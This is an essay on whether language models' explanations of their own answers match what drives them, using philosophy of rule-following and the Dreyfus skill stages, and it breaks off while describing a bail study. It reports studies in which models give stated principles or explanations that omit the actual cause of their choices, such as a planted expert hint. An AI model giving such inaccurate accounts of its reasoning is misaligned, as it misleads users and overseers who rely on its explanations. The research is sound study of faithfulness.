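# Language models' accounts of their own procedures, tested against the Dreyfus stages of skill

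## What it means for a stated rule to match behaviour

When a user asks a large language model, a computer program that produces text in reply to text, how it reached an answer, it usually names a method. This reply is a self-report, meaning anything a person or model says about how it produced its own answer or action. Philosophers and psychologists argued about the accuracy of human self-reports long before language models existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, held that people learn a skill by following rules and leave the rules behind over five stages, so the rules an expert states no longer describe what guides the work. The accuracy of self-reports is easier to test in language models, because researchers can run a model again on altered inputs and inspect the numbers inside it.

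*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma given to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would therefore follow a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Both of GPT-5.2's choices kill the men and so fit an unstated rule, "spare the women", but two cases are far too few to show that the model was following such a rule.

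### How a model learns, and what its training rewards

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development in stages, the first of which is collecting and cleaning an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, an algorithm then gradually changes the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The examples include people's explanations of how they do things, so the model learns to produce explanations too.

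Developers then train the model further. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights on a chosen task or style. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the usual objective as follows, where $D$ is a set of inputs $x$ paired with approved outputs $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)$$

Training on approved outputs looks for the weights that make those outputs most probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score may reflect human preferences or a check that an answer is correct.

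Both methods grade each response by itself, and Pres and colleagues trace a range of failures to this. Training may reward a good answer to one question and a good-sounding explanation of that answer, but neither objective tests whether the explanation matches what the model does on the next question. A self-report can therefore score highly by resembling the explanations people give, though it might still be accurate. Pres and colleagues allow that this sort of training can produce consistency across questions if the data are broad enough, but the objective doesn't require it.

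A model can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it generalises differently from fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the same material, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One set of sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as Daphne Barrington being the director of a particular film. After fine-tuning on these sentences, the model almost never picked the right name when given only the description, but it almost always did when the same sentences were in the prompt.

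The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, and fine-tuning alone produced some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, and in-context learning again did better, especially with few examples. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites this and earlier work to support the view that in-context learning and fine-tuning use quite different mechanisms.

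So it matters where a model got its rule. If the rule is in the prompt, the model can report it by copying it. If fine-tuning put the rule into the weights, the model has no text in which to look it up, and the failed reversals suggest that a model cannot always freely restate what its weights contain. An accurate report of a fine-tuned rule would therefore be more impressive.

### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

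Many models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can help produce the answer because the model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, including the steps. Whether they do help in a given case has to be tested by experiment, since a model may write five steps and then give the answer it would have given without them.

An explanation that a model gives after its answer cannot have helped produce that answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes such an explanation as a separate computation, a further pass through the network with the finished answer as part of the input. This second computation need not use whatever drove the first, and it could build a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone.

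Eftekharizadeh tested this by planting a cause in the prompt. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, followed a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Adding the sentence raised the rate at which models chose that option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. When asked why they had chosen it, the models gave the expert as a reason in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of their explanations, respectively.

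These are small models, and Eftekharizadeh switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Mayne and colleagues point out that planted hints of this kind work less and less well on frontier models, which makes the test less informative there. A more lasting problem is that the transcripts can't show why an explanation omits the expert's opinion. The computation behind the explanation may not have used the opinion, or it may have used it without the model naming it. Eftekharizadeh concludes that only an examination of the computation could tell the two apart.

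### Fitting a rule and following it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. He imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and one modern, which allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, because both describe it truly. But each guides only the boys who learned from it, because, in Quine's words, "guiding is a matter of cause and effect".

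Quine added a second condition, that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. On this view, native speakers of English are mostly not guided by rules of grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky disagreed, and held that speakers have one particular set of rules in mind without being able to state it. Quine asked what evidence supported this. Two equivalent grammars yield the same sentences, so a record of sentences cannot decide between them. He thought asking the speakers would not help either, because the investigator has no independent way to tell which answer is correct.

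The second condition is a problem for a study of self-reports because it makes the ability to state a rule part of following it, so nobody could follow a rule and misreport it. The causal part of Quine's distinction is the useful one. A speaker or a model follows a rule if something in it corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour, and merely fits the rule if the behaviour conforms for whatever reason.

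In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "the rule by which he proceeds" might mean the hypothesis that best describes what an observer sees, the rule the person looks up, or the rule the person gives when asked. The three can differ. Wittgenstein also considered a case in which observation reveals no clear rule and the person, when asked, offers one and then withdraws it. He wondered what the phrase could still mean in that case.

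Even a long record of behaviour fits more than one rule. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes the best-known illustration, which Saul Kripke devised in a book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well, an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about the person settles which operation they meant. Testing a language model doesn't involve a claim that large, but the example shows that choosing between two candidate rules requires a case where they give different answers.

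### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects how a model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts this with plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but leave out the computation that mattered. The paper also notes that nobody observes the process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness removes some of the confusion. A self-report is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts what the speaker does over a wide range of cases, including unusual ones, and mechanistically faithful if it correctly describes the internal process that produced the answer.

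Mayne and colleagues measure something close to the first. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the first model will answer the related one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

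NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. A score of 100% means that the explanation made prediction perfect, 0% that it made no difference, and a negative score that it made prediction worse. Scores ranged from 11% to 36.5% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. With explanations from the best models, the predictor made about a third fewer mistakes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. Explanations therefore help a good deal on average, but a user with only one explanation cannot tell whether it is helpful or misleading.

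Part of the shortfall arises because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which no fixed rule can predict. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would score only 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for the smaller part of the gap between that score and 100%.

A high enough behavioural score could stand in for the mechanistic kind if two models made the same predictions exactly when they used the same reasoning process. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says existing tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg first spelled out in 2020, and objects that it is hard to reconcile with models whose outputs vary from run to run. Quine's schoolboys are a more basic counterexample, because they produce exactly the same sentences using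 different rules.

Evidence for mechanistic faithfulness has to come from a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network while it processes a given input. The main method is intervention, in which researchers change activations and check whether the output changes as hypothesized. The results are easy to misread. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the activations that very accurately recorded which option the expert had named. Editing that pattern shifted the model's explanation, but a pattern extracted by the same procedure from scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore judged it "not established" that the explanation drew on the expert's opinion, though the model may have used the opinion by some route the test missed.

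### A worked example: sorting loan applications

Self-reports also differ in form. A procedural report names the steps or rule used, such as "I carried the one". A counterfactual report describes how the answer would change if part of the input were changed or removed. Pres and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptions of what separates two nearly identical inputs and descriptions of a property that many cases share. They apply it to both behaviour ("I would refuse this request but not that one") and internal mechanisms.

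In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, and the model approves about half. When asked how it decides, it gives the rule "I approve applicants who earn more than 40,000 a year." An auditor checks this procedural report against 100 ordinary applications and finds that it matches the model's decision in 96 of them. She then shuffles the incomes at random among 100 applications, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. The stated rule now matches 55 of the 100 decisions, compared with about 50 expected from flipping a coin.

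The model may be deciding by savings, which would explain both figures. Ordinary applicants with high incomes mostly have savings too, so a rule about income and a rule about savings select nearly the same people until the shuffle breaks the link. The model's statement also contributes less to the 96 than it seems to. Suppose an observer who hadn't read the statement could guess 90 of the ordinary decisions, because banks tend to favour people with money, but only 50 of the altered ones. By the formula above, the statement then scores (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.6 on ordinary cases and (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.1 on altered ones.

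Behavioural faithfulness would require a statement to match the model's decisions on both sets. "I approve applicants whose savings cover three monthly repayments" might match 95 decisions in each. The strength of that evidence depends on how the cases were altered. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one feature at a time misses how features work together, and that careless edits create unrealistic cases. They took their altered cases from real records that differed in at most two features. The auditor's shuffle is cruder and will produce some unrealistic applicants, such as students who earn a surgeon's salary.

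A counterfactual report, such as "With half your savings I would have refused you", is a weaker claim than a description of the model's method because it doesn't specify any steps. An auditor can test it by editing one line of the application, and it could be correct even if the model misdescribed its method. Conversely, "I compared your savings with your repayments" might accurately describe how the model handled one application, even though it treats self-employed applicants differently. Anyone who took that statement for a general rule would predict the decisions on those applicants badly.

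Mechanistic faithfulness would require more than predicting every decision correctly. The model might multiply the repayment by three and compare the result with the savings, or divide the savings by three and compare that with the repayment. The two methods give the same decision on every possible application, just as the two grammars agree on every sentence, so testing more altered cases cannot show which one the model uses. To support the first description, the auditor would have to find activations that carry the tripled repayment, change them while keeping the application the same, and see the decision flip where the description predicts. She would also have to check that an edit of the same size, unrelated to repayments, does not flip it.

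## The Dreyfus stages and what they predict about self-reports

The Dreyfus brothers developed their account of skill at the University of California, Berkeley, with money from the US Air Force, which wanted advice on training pilots for emergencies. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), they proposed that a learner starts with abstract rules supplied by an instructor and gradually comes to rely on experience with concrete cases instead. The philosophers and psychologists they were arguing against held that a learner starts from particular cases and abstracts increasingly sophisticated rules from them.

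### From novice to expert

*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) follows a driver and a chess player through all five stages, describing what they perceive and how they choose an action. We mostly have to infer what they could truthfully report, though *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* (Stuart Dreyfus, 1981) comments on this at several points.

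A novice driver watches the speedometer and shifts into second gear when the needle points to ten. A novice chess player knows a fixed value for each type of piece, and exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more than the lost ones. Anyone can recognise these features without experience of driving or chess, and the instructor's rules tie each one directly to an action. Novices who follow the rules perform poorly, because the car stalls on a hill and the chess player is fooled by any opponent who sacrifices a valuable piece to gain an advantage. But the novice's self-report can be complete. A driver who says "I changed gear because the needle reached ten" has given the feature, the rule and the action, and can also correctly report that at eight they would have stayed in first.

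Advanced beginners also use "aspects", which people learn to recognise only by meeting examples. The driver shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. The chess player attacks a weakened king's side, although nobody can define exactly when a king's side is weak. Both could still report the maxim they followed, but the driver could not say what makes an engine sound as if it is racing. Dreyfus notes that people are not aware of having learned rules for this. At this stage, self-reports therefore leave out how the speaker recognised the situation.

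As learners gain experience, they notice an overwhelming number of aspects in each situation. Competent performers cope by choosing a plan, which determines what they attend to. A driver leaving the freeway considers the speed, the road surface and how much time matters, concludes that the car is going too fast, and then decides whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. A chess player decides to attack the enemy king and then ignores the weaknesses the attack creates in their own position. Both choose consciously, so both could report the plan and the considerations behind it. They would struggle to give a general rule for choosing plans, because there are more kinds of situation than any instructor could list.

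At the proficient stage, performers see what to aim for without deliberating. A driver approaching a curve on a rainy day feels that the car is going dangerously fast, and a chess master sees almost at once that the position calls for an attack. Both still have to work out how to respond, and they could report that calculation accurately. They could say much less about how they saw the goal. The chess player might say "attack" if asked, but Dreyfus regards this as a groping attempt to name a pattern of what stands out as important. He adds that proficient performers understand much more than the elements they can name.

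Experts see how to respond as immediately as they see what the situation requires. An expert driver lifts off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount, and may not notice having slowed down if deep in conversation. A chess grandmaster has a compelling sense of the best move. This ability, called holistic discrimination, is recognising a whole situation as a kind that calls for a certain response, without combining separate features by rule. Experts could truthfully report what they did, if they noticed it, and say that it felt right, but they could not truthfully give the rule they used because, on this account, they did not use one.

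### The table of 1980 and the change of names

Dreyfus and Dreyfus originally defined the stages by four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form. At each new stage, one more function changes from primitive to sophisticated, always in the same order.

| Mental function | Novice | Competence | Proficiency | Expertise | Mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Situational | Situational | Situational |
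| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | Holistic | Holistic | Holistic |
| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | Intuitive | Intuitive |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Absorbed |

Recollection becomes situational when the learner can recognise something, such as an engine sound, by its similarity to past examples. Recognition becomes holistic when whole situations look familiar and some parts stand out. Decision becomes intuitive when recognising the situation is enough to produce the response, and awareness becomes absorbed when performers stop monitoring what they do. Recognition and decision matter most for self-reports. Someone who recognises situations holistically but decides analytically still has a calculation to report. Once decision becomes intuitive too, there is normally no conscious calculation to report.

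The names of the stages changed within a year. Stuart Dreyfus's paper of February 1981 already has the list that the brothers used in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The old competence stage became the advanced beginner stage, and "competent" now meant someone who consciously chooses a plan, for which the 1980 table has no column. The new list dropped mastery, which the brothers had already conceded involved no mental capacity beyond expertise, only moments of intense absorption. The change can mislead anyone comparing the two versions, because a pilot who has learned to recognise that the plane is close to stalling is competent in the 1980 report and an advanced beginner under the later names.

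### What the model rests on

Most of the evidence comes from people describing their own learning. Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew on the ethnographer David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies of how chess players see the board, and on pilot interviews and flight manuals. They adapted Sudnow's findings about jazz into examples about learning a foreign language because more readers have learned a language.

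The flying examples have a similar history. In a 1995 interview, published as *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (Shields, Dorn and colleagues, 1996), Hubert Dreyfus recalled that he and his brother Stuart knew nothing about pilots when they started, so they decided to think about cars and drivers and change these to planes and pilots when they handed in the work. Stuart began by asking himself what he had done when he learned to drive and play chess.

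Descriptions like these are a reasonable source of hypotheses and good evidence of how a skill feels at different times, but they are weak evidence that learners in general pass through five stages in a fixed order. A manual is even weaker evidence about experts, because it shows only what instructors tell beginners. The brothers knew their method would look unscientific. They replied that laboratory tasks remove the familiar context in which skill operates, and cited a study in which judges setting bail followed the published guidelines in the laboratory but not in court.

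Dreyfus supports his theory with self-reports, even though the theory holds that experts' self-reports are unreliable. He distrusts introspection about which rules a person has learned, but trusts people's memories of whether their thinking was slow or fast, conscious or not. He invites readers to check the stages against their own experience, and to accept his conclusions only if the descriptions match it. The distinction between the two kinds of self-report is fair, but remembering no rule in mind shows only that no rule was conscious. Dreyfus concedes that he has no argument in principle against unconscious rules, and rests his case on the lack of experimental evidence for them.

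The brothers also ran one trial of their own. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. His opponent was a slightly weaker master-level player. Dreyfus reports that Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games, even with his "analytical mind completely occupied by adding numbers".

Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, object that the published description doesn't give the difference in strength between the players, compare Kaplan's moves while adding with his moves when he wasn't, or establish how far the setting affected his opponent. The missing comparison is the most serious omission. If Kaplan would normally have scored eight points out of ten against this opponent and scored six while adding, he would still have more than held his own, even though adding had made his play considerably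 worse. Gobet and Chassy cite a larger controlled experiment in which a demanding second task made chess players choose substantially worse moves. The experiment used positions that called for precise calculation, so it doesn't rule out that players can judge the general character of a position while their attention is elsewhere.

The trial therefore suggests only that a very strong player can play good chess with much less conscious analysis than usual. It can't show that such players skip analysis when they have time for it. It also tested one player at one level of skill, so it provides no evidence about the stages. Nobody seems to have asked Kaplan to explain his moves, so the trial isn't direct evidence about self-reports either.

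### Asking experts for their rules

Dreyfus and Dreyfus make the argument about self-reports in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay first published in 1984 and later revised. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's facts and rules of thumb to a narrow problem. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood diseases from blood test results. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, believed that professionals do almost all their thinking by reasoning, and that experts carry a store of working rules. The builder's job was to extract those rules from the expert and program them into the computer.

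The brothers compare this with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet, for the standard by which he recognises piety. Euthyphro offers examples but cannot give a rule when Socrates presses him for one. Feigenbaum had much the same experience with experts, who would agree with a rule he proposed and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients, or enough rocks, would know it wasn't true.

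Plato thought experts can't state the principles they use because they learned them once and have since forgotten them. Feigenbaum thought the knowledge had been "compiled", as when we tie our shoelaces without attending to steps we once had to think through. Both explanations assume that experts still use the rules. The Dreyfus brothers hold that there are no rules to recover, because the expert is distinguishing thousands of special cases. They write that an expert pressed for rules "is forced to remember rules he no longer uses", which returns him to the level of a beginner, who can state the rules learned in school.

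The Dreyfus brothers use this to explain why expert systems disappointed. A computer applies rules faster and more accurately than a person, so if experts worked by the rules they state, a program using those rules should do at least as well. In the brothers' account, the programs beat beginners but never matched the experts who had supplied the rules. Their main example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which used rules he had collected from masters. It once beat a state champion, who then defeated it in six games played by mail.

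This shortfall is good evidence that the experts used more than the rules they stated, but it doesn't show that they used no rules. Samuel, unlike the brothers, concluded from the same facts that masters don't know enough about their own thinking to report it. If experts have rules they can't easily recall, patient interviewing might recover more of them, and the program should improve. If the brothers are right, interviewing will yield textbook rules followed by endless exceptions.

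The brothers also expected researchers to give up trying to build intelligent computers out of rules and features, a prediction that has proved less accurate. Gobet and Chassy point out that the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and that Deep Fritz beat his successor Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two in 2006, both by searching through possible moves with no holistic understanding of the position. These results refute the claim that such programs cannot reach expert level. They are little evidence for or against the claim about self-reports, because a program can win by searching whether or not a grandmaster's stated rules describe how the grandmaster plays.

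### Four predictions

The brothers never set out a list of predictions about self-reports. Four follow from what they wrote, with varying amounts of help.

The omission prediction is that self-reports leave out more of what guides performance as skill grows. It assumes that skilled people distinguish far more situations than they have words for. Hubert Dreyfus told Shields and colleagues that surgeons must have thousands of ways of cutting and probably have names for four or five. In one place the Dreyfus brothers write that a strong chess player can distinguish 50,000 types of position, and in another they write 100,000. The prediction also assumes that people can report only what they are aware of and can put into words. If both assumptions hold, an expert's report will miss most of the distinctions that matter. Hubert Dreyfus states this conclusion for experts, whose stored experience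 he calls unavailable to the conscious mind, but it is an inference that the omissions grow from stage to stage. The prediction is about the share of the performance that a report explains, since experts may well talk for longer than novices and still leave out more.

The textbook prediction is that an expert pressed for rules will state the ones taught to beginners, which no longer guide the expert's performance. It assumes that the expert learned from explicit rules, that recognition has since replaced them, and that someone who has to answer with a rule will give one they remember. The Dreyfus brothers assert all three assumptions and the prediction itself. A proper test has to compare the stated rule with both the manual and the expert's behaviour. Hubert Dreyfus's best example makes both comparisons. He recalled that Air Force psychologists tracked the eye movements of instructor pilots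 and found that the pilots did not follow the rule for scanning instruments that they had learned and still taught.

The brothers elsewhere describe a different kind of inaccurate report. Dreyfus suggests that an executive who has to justify a decision already made will notice mainly the considerations in its favour and weight them to produce the desired result. Such a justification needn't draw on a textbook, so a stated rule may be inaccurate even if it appears in no manual. The brothers don't say when to expect each kind of report. A plausible guess is that questions about general method elicit textbook rules, and questions about a particular decision elicit justifications.

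The interference prediction is that attending to rules, or stating them, during skilled performance makes it worse. Experts normally respond as soon as they recognise the situation. Thinking about rules replaces that response with a slower procedure from a lower stage, at which people perform less well. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that an expert pilot who suddenly reflects on what he is doing flies worse and has the disconcerting sense of controlling a complicated mechanism. A year later Stuart Dreyfus wrote nearly the same sentence about drivers, so the two passages should probably not count as separate observations. Extending the prediction to stating rules aloud is an inference, and so is the expectation that novices would suffer little because they already attend to rules. The prediction does not imply that explaining a performance afterwards does any harm.

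On the Dreyfus brothers' account, intuition works by similarity to past situations, so it is little help when an expert has met nothing similar. They accept that the expert then calculates from rules and facts, as the traditional picture holds, and Hubert Dreyfus told interviewers that such a problem has to be solved "step by step". We can infer that if people can report conscious steps more accurately than recognition, experts' self-reports should be more accurate in unfamiliar cases than in routine ones, even though experts perform worse in the unfamiliar ones.

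Dreyfus says that experienced drivers react almost automatically to a wide range of conditions, but cannot accurately work out how they would respond to a case described only by speed, visibility and the state of the road. They would reason out an answer instead of recognizing the situation as they do on the road. Experts' counterfactual reports could therefore be wrong even about the kinds of cases they handle every day.

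### Stages and stored patterns

Gobet and Chassy argue that the evidence for stages is poor. People can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfus brothers accept that a person's level varies from problem to problem, but Gobet and Chassy reply that the stages are then only suggestive, which undermines one of the theory's main contributions. This objection doesn't defeat the four predictions, because they require only a gradual shift from rules to recognition. But researchers testing them should measure people's skill at the task they are reporting on, rather than their general standing in the field.

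Gobet and Chassy also object that in physics the progression runs the other way from the brothers' move from abstract to concrete. Experts solve problems at a deep, abstract level, while novices work with superficial, concrete features. This matters for the textbook prediction because a physicist asked for a rule might state a principle that beginners don't use, and it might be the right one. Gobet and Chassy think experts gain both quick recognition of concrete patterns and a better command of abstractions.

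Gobet and Chassy also offer a rival account of intuition, which builds on the work of the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In Simon's theory, an expert has learned a very large number of patterns, or chunks, many of them linked to a possible action. For example, a chess player may have learned that a certain arrangement of pawns near the king makes a bishop sacrifice worth considering. Seeing the pawns then brings the sacrifice to mind without any search. Gobet and Chassy add templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Templates let an expert take in most of a position quickly.

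Part of this theory exists as a computer program, CHREST, which learns patterns by moving a simulated eye over positions from masters' games. It reproduces many features of how people look at and remember chess positions, including stronger players' slight advantage in remembering pieces placed at random. In CHREST, this advantage arises because a few familiar small patterns turn up by chance even in a random arrangement. It is hard to see how a theory of whole-situation recognition would explain it, since a random position doesn't resemble any whole position the player has seen.

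The brothers had objected that a position contains many chunks, which will suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player settles on one. A related program, CHUMP, resolves this in principle by combining the number of recognised patterns that favour a move with how often the move went with each pattern in training. But CHUMP could not look ahead and played weakly, so it falls well short of showing that stored patterns are enough for expert chess.

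The dispute matters less for self-reports, because both theories imply that experts will leave things out. If Gobet and Chassy are right, experts do follow rules of a kind, since a pattern linked to an action guides behaviour in Quine's causal sense, and the Dreyfus brothers are wrong to say that experts follow none. But Gobet and Chassy also assume that people are unaware of the processes by which they recognise a pattern, so evidence of omissions cannot decide between the two theories. Evidence that experts grasp a situation as a whole cannot do so either, as *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a prediction of both.

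### Experts who think while performing

Gobet has also criticised the brothers for claiming that experts don't deliberate. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) call this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*. In *Mind over Machine*, the claim that experts don't solve problems or make decisions applies only "when things are proceeding normally", and the same chapter has a section on what experts do when they are unsure. For example, a chess master may work through a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively.

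In what Dreyfus and Dreyfus call "deliberative rationality", the expert questions an intuition, perhaps by trying to see the situation another way, rather than going back to applying rules. Hubert Dreyfus's example was an Israeli fighter pilot who had just shot down a skilled opponent and assumed the next one was skilled too. The second opponent kept surprising him until the pilot realised he was facing a beginner who was doing everything wrong.

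The reply is fair to what the brothers wrote, but it makes their claim harder to test. If any expert found deliberating can count as being in abnormal circumstances, no observation could refute the claim. The problem is acute in chess because, according to Gobet and Chassy, nearly every game between masters reaches a point where precise calculation is crucial. Stuart Dreyfus argued in 1981 that chess is a special case, because a player can picture a future position completely and judge it as if it were on the board, which a business manager can't do with next year's market. He also thought calculation wasn't essential in chess, since masters play almost as well with ten seconds a move. Gobet and Chassy reply that less thinking time does lower the standard of play, though they agree that grandmasters still play well.

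The philosopher Barbara Montero (2019) argues in *Chess and the conscious mind* that players deliberate consciously even in games that allow each of them one minute in total, where the brothers' case ought to be strongest. In a game of forty moves, that leaves a second and a half per move, far less than Kaplan had. Montero draws on two small studies she ran, on players' own accounts, and on a theoretical distinction between automatic skills and consciously controlled ones. The evidence is modest, and the players' accounts have the same weakness as the brothers' sources, since a player who remembers deliberating may be reconstructing what must have happened.

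If Montero is right, the interference prediction is too broad. Players could think consciously about which move to play and still play well at great speed, and only thinking about rules or their own technique would be expected to harm their play. The omission prediction would also be too broad, because an expert who deliberates has something to report.

Gobet (2012), in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, finds both sides too extreme and argues that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search. Stichter (2015), in *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, describes how the two might combine when an expert meets something unusual. A course of action comes to mind intuitively, and the expert then checks it by imagining how it would turn out. Stichter thinks experts may be able to describe some of the checking, but not necessarily why the idea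 occurred to them. On this view, a single self-report could describe the checking accurately but give the wrong origin for the idea, or none.

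## Studies of skilled people: what they report and what they do

Much of the research on what skilled people can report uses golf putting. A putt takes a few seconds, golfers can repeat it dozens of times on an indoor green, and anyone can see whether the ball went in. Golfers also have a handicap, a number that falls as their play improves, so researchers can sort them by skill.

### What golfers remember of a putt

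In 2001, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr published the best-known test of the omission prediction. They asked novice and expert golfers to describe their last putt in writing, in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson report in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that the novices gave about two more steps on the mechanics of the stroke, such as where they put their hands, than the experts did.

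Bermúdez's *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?* describes a study in which golfers listed the steps of a typical putt and later the steps of their own last putt. The experts' general lists were longer than the novices', but their accounts of their own putts were the shortest of all. Since the experts clearly had the vocabulary, the usual explanation is "expertise-induced amnesia", meaning that a practised stroke needs little attention and leaves little in memory. The Dreyfus brothers expected omissions for a slightly different reason, which was that experts distinguish more situations than they have words for.

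The number of steps in a report doesn't show what share of the performance it explains. Suppose a novice's putt depends on eight things and she reports seven, while an expert's depends on forty and he reports five. The novice has covered 88% and the expert 13%. But if practice has reduced the expert's putt to those five things, his report is complete. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a list of what guided the putt from a source other than the golfer, which Beilock and Carr didn't have.

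Arsal and colleagues got nearly the opposite result by having 52 golfers say their thoughts aloud while putting from about one metre and two metres. The more skilled half, with an average handicap of 4.4, voiced 5.97 relevant thoughts per putt, compared with 4.08 for the less skilled half, whose handicap averaged 23.2. The skilled golfers voiced about twice as many thoughts about strategy, such as judging the distance or choosing a path for the ball. The two groups didn't differ reliably in thoughts about mechanics, which averaged less than one per putt.

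### Explaining an action and thinking aloud

These two instructions reflect an older disagreement. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who say what caused their behaviour have often inferred the cause, much as an onlooker would. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are currently attending to, as long as they voice it without trying to explain it.

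Arsal and colleagues, including Ericsson, think Beilock and Carr collected the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. One expert in the 2001 experiment wrote that he looked at the target, took the putter back, swung through the ball and looked up again. Anyone watching could have written that, and it would probably describe his other putts too, so it is weak evidence of what he remembered about this one.

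Arsal and colleagues first trained their golfers on simple problems until they voiced their thoughts without adding explanations. Thinking aloud slowed putts from 17.9 to 22.4 seconds but did not make them less accurate. One weakness is that the experimenter knew which golfers were skilled and may have encouraged them to say more.

Ericsson and Simon's position on thinking aloud is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's doubts, because the first concerns what people are thinking and the second concerns what causes their behavior. A golfer may correctly report that she was thinking about the slope but be wrong that it made her aim left. A procedural report is a claim about causes, so Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to it even if Ericsson and Simon are right.

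A golfer may also accurately report a thought that contributes nothing to the stroke. Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002), in *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, had golfers putt while listening for particular words in a recording. The experienced golfers putted as accurately as they did undisturbed, and they recognised more of the words afterwards than novices did. If each putt had depended on half a dozen deliberate thoughts, the word search should have made them less accurate. This is evidence only about easy putts, since a putt on a sloping green in a tournament may need more thought than one on a laboratory carpet.

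The omission prediction looks plausible for the mechanics of a stroke but doubtful for strategy. Skilled golfers seem to have more to report about where to aim, which fits Montero's objection that experts deliberate.

### Judges in the laboratory and in court

The bail study that the Dreyfus brothers cited comes close to a proper test of the textbook prediction. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, gave 18 San Diego judges eight written robbery cases each and asked how much bail they would set. The cases varied in the accused's criminal record and local ties, and in the bail amounts that the prosecutor and the defence attorney recommended.

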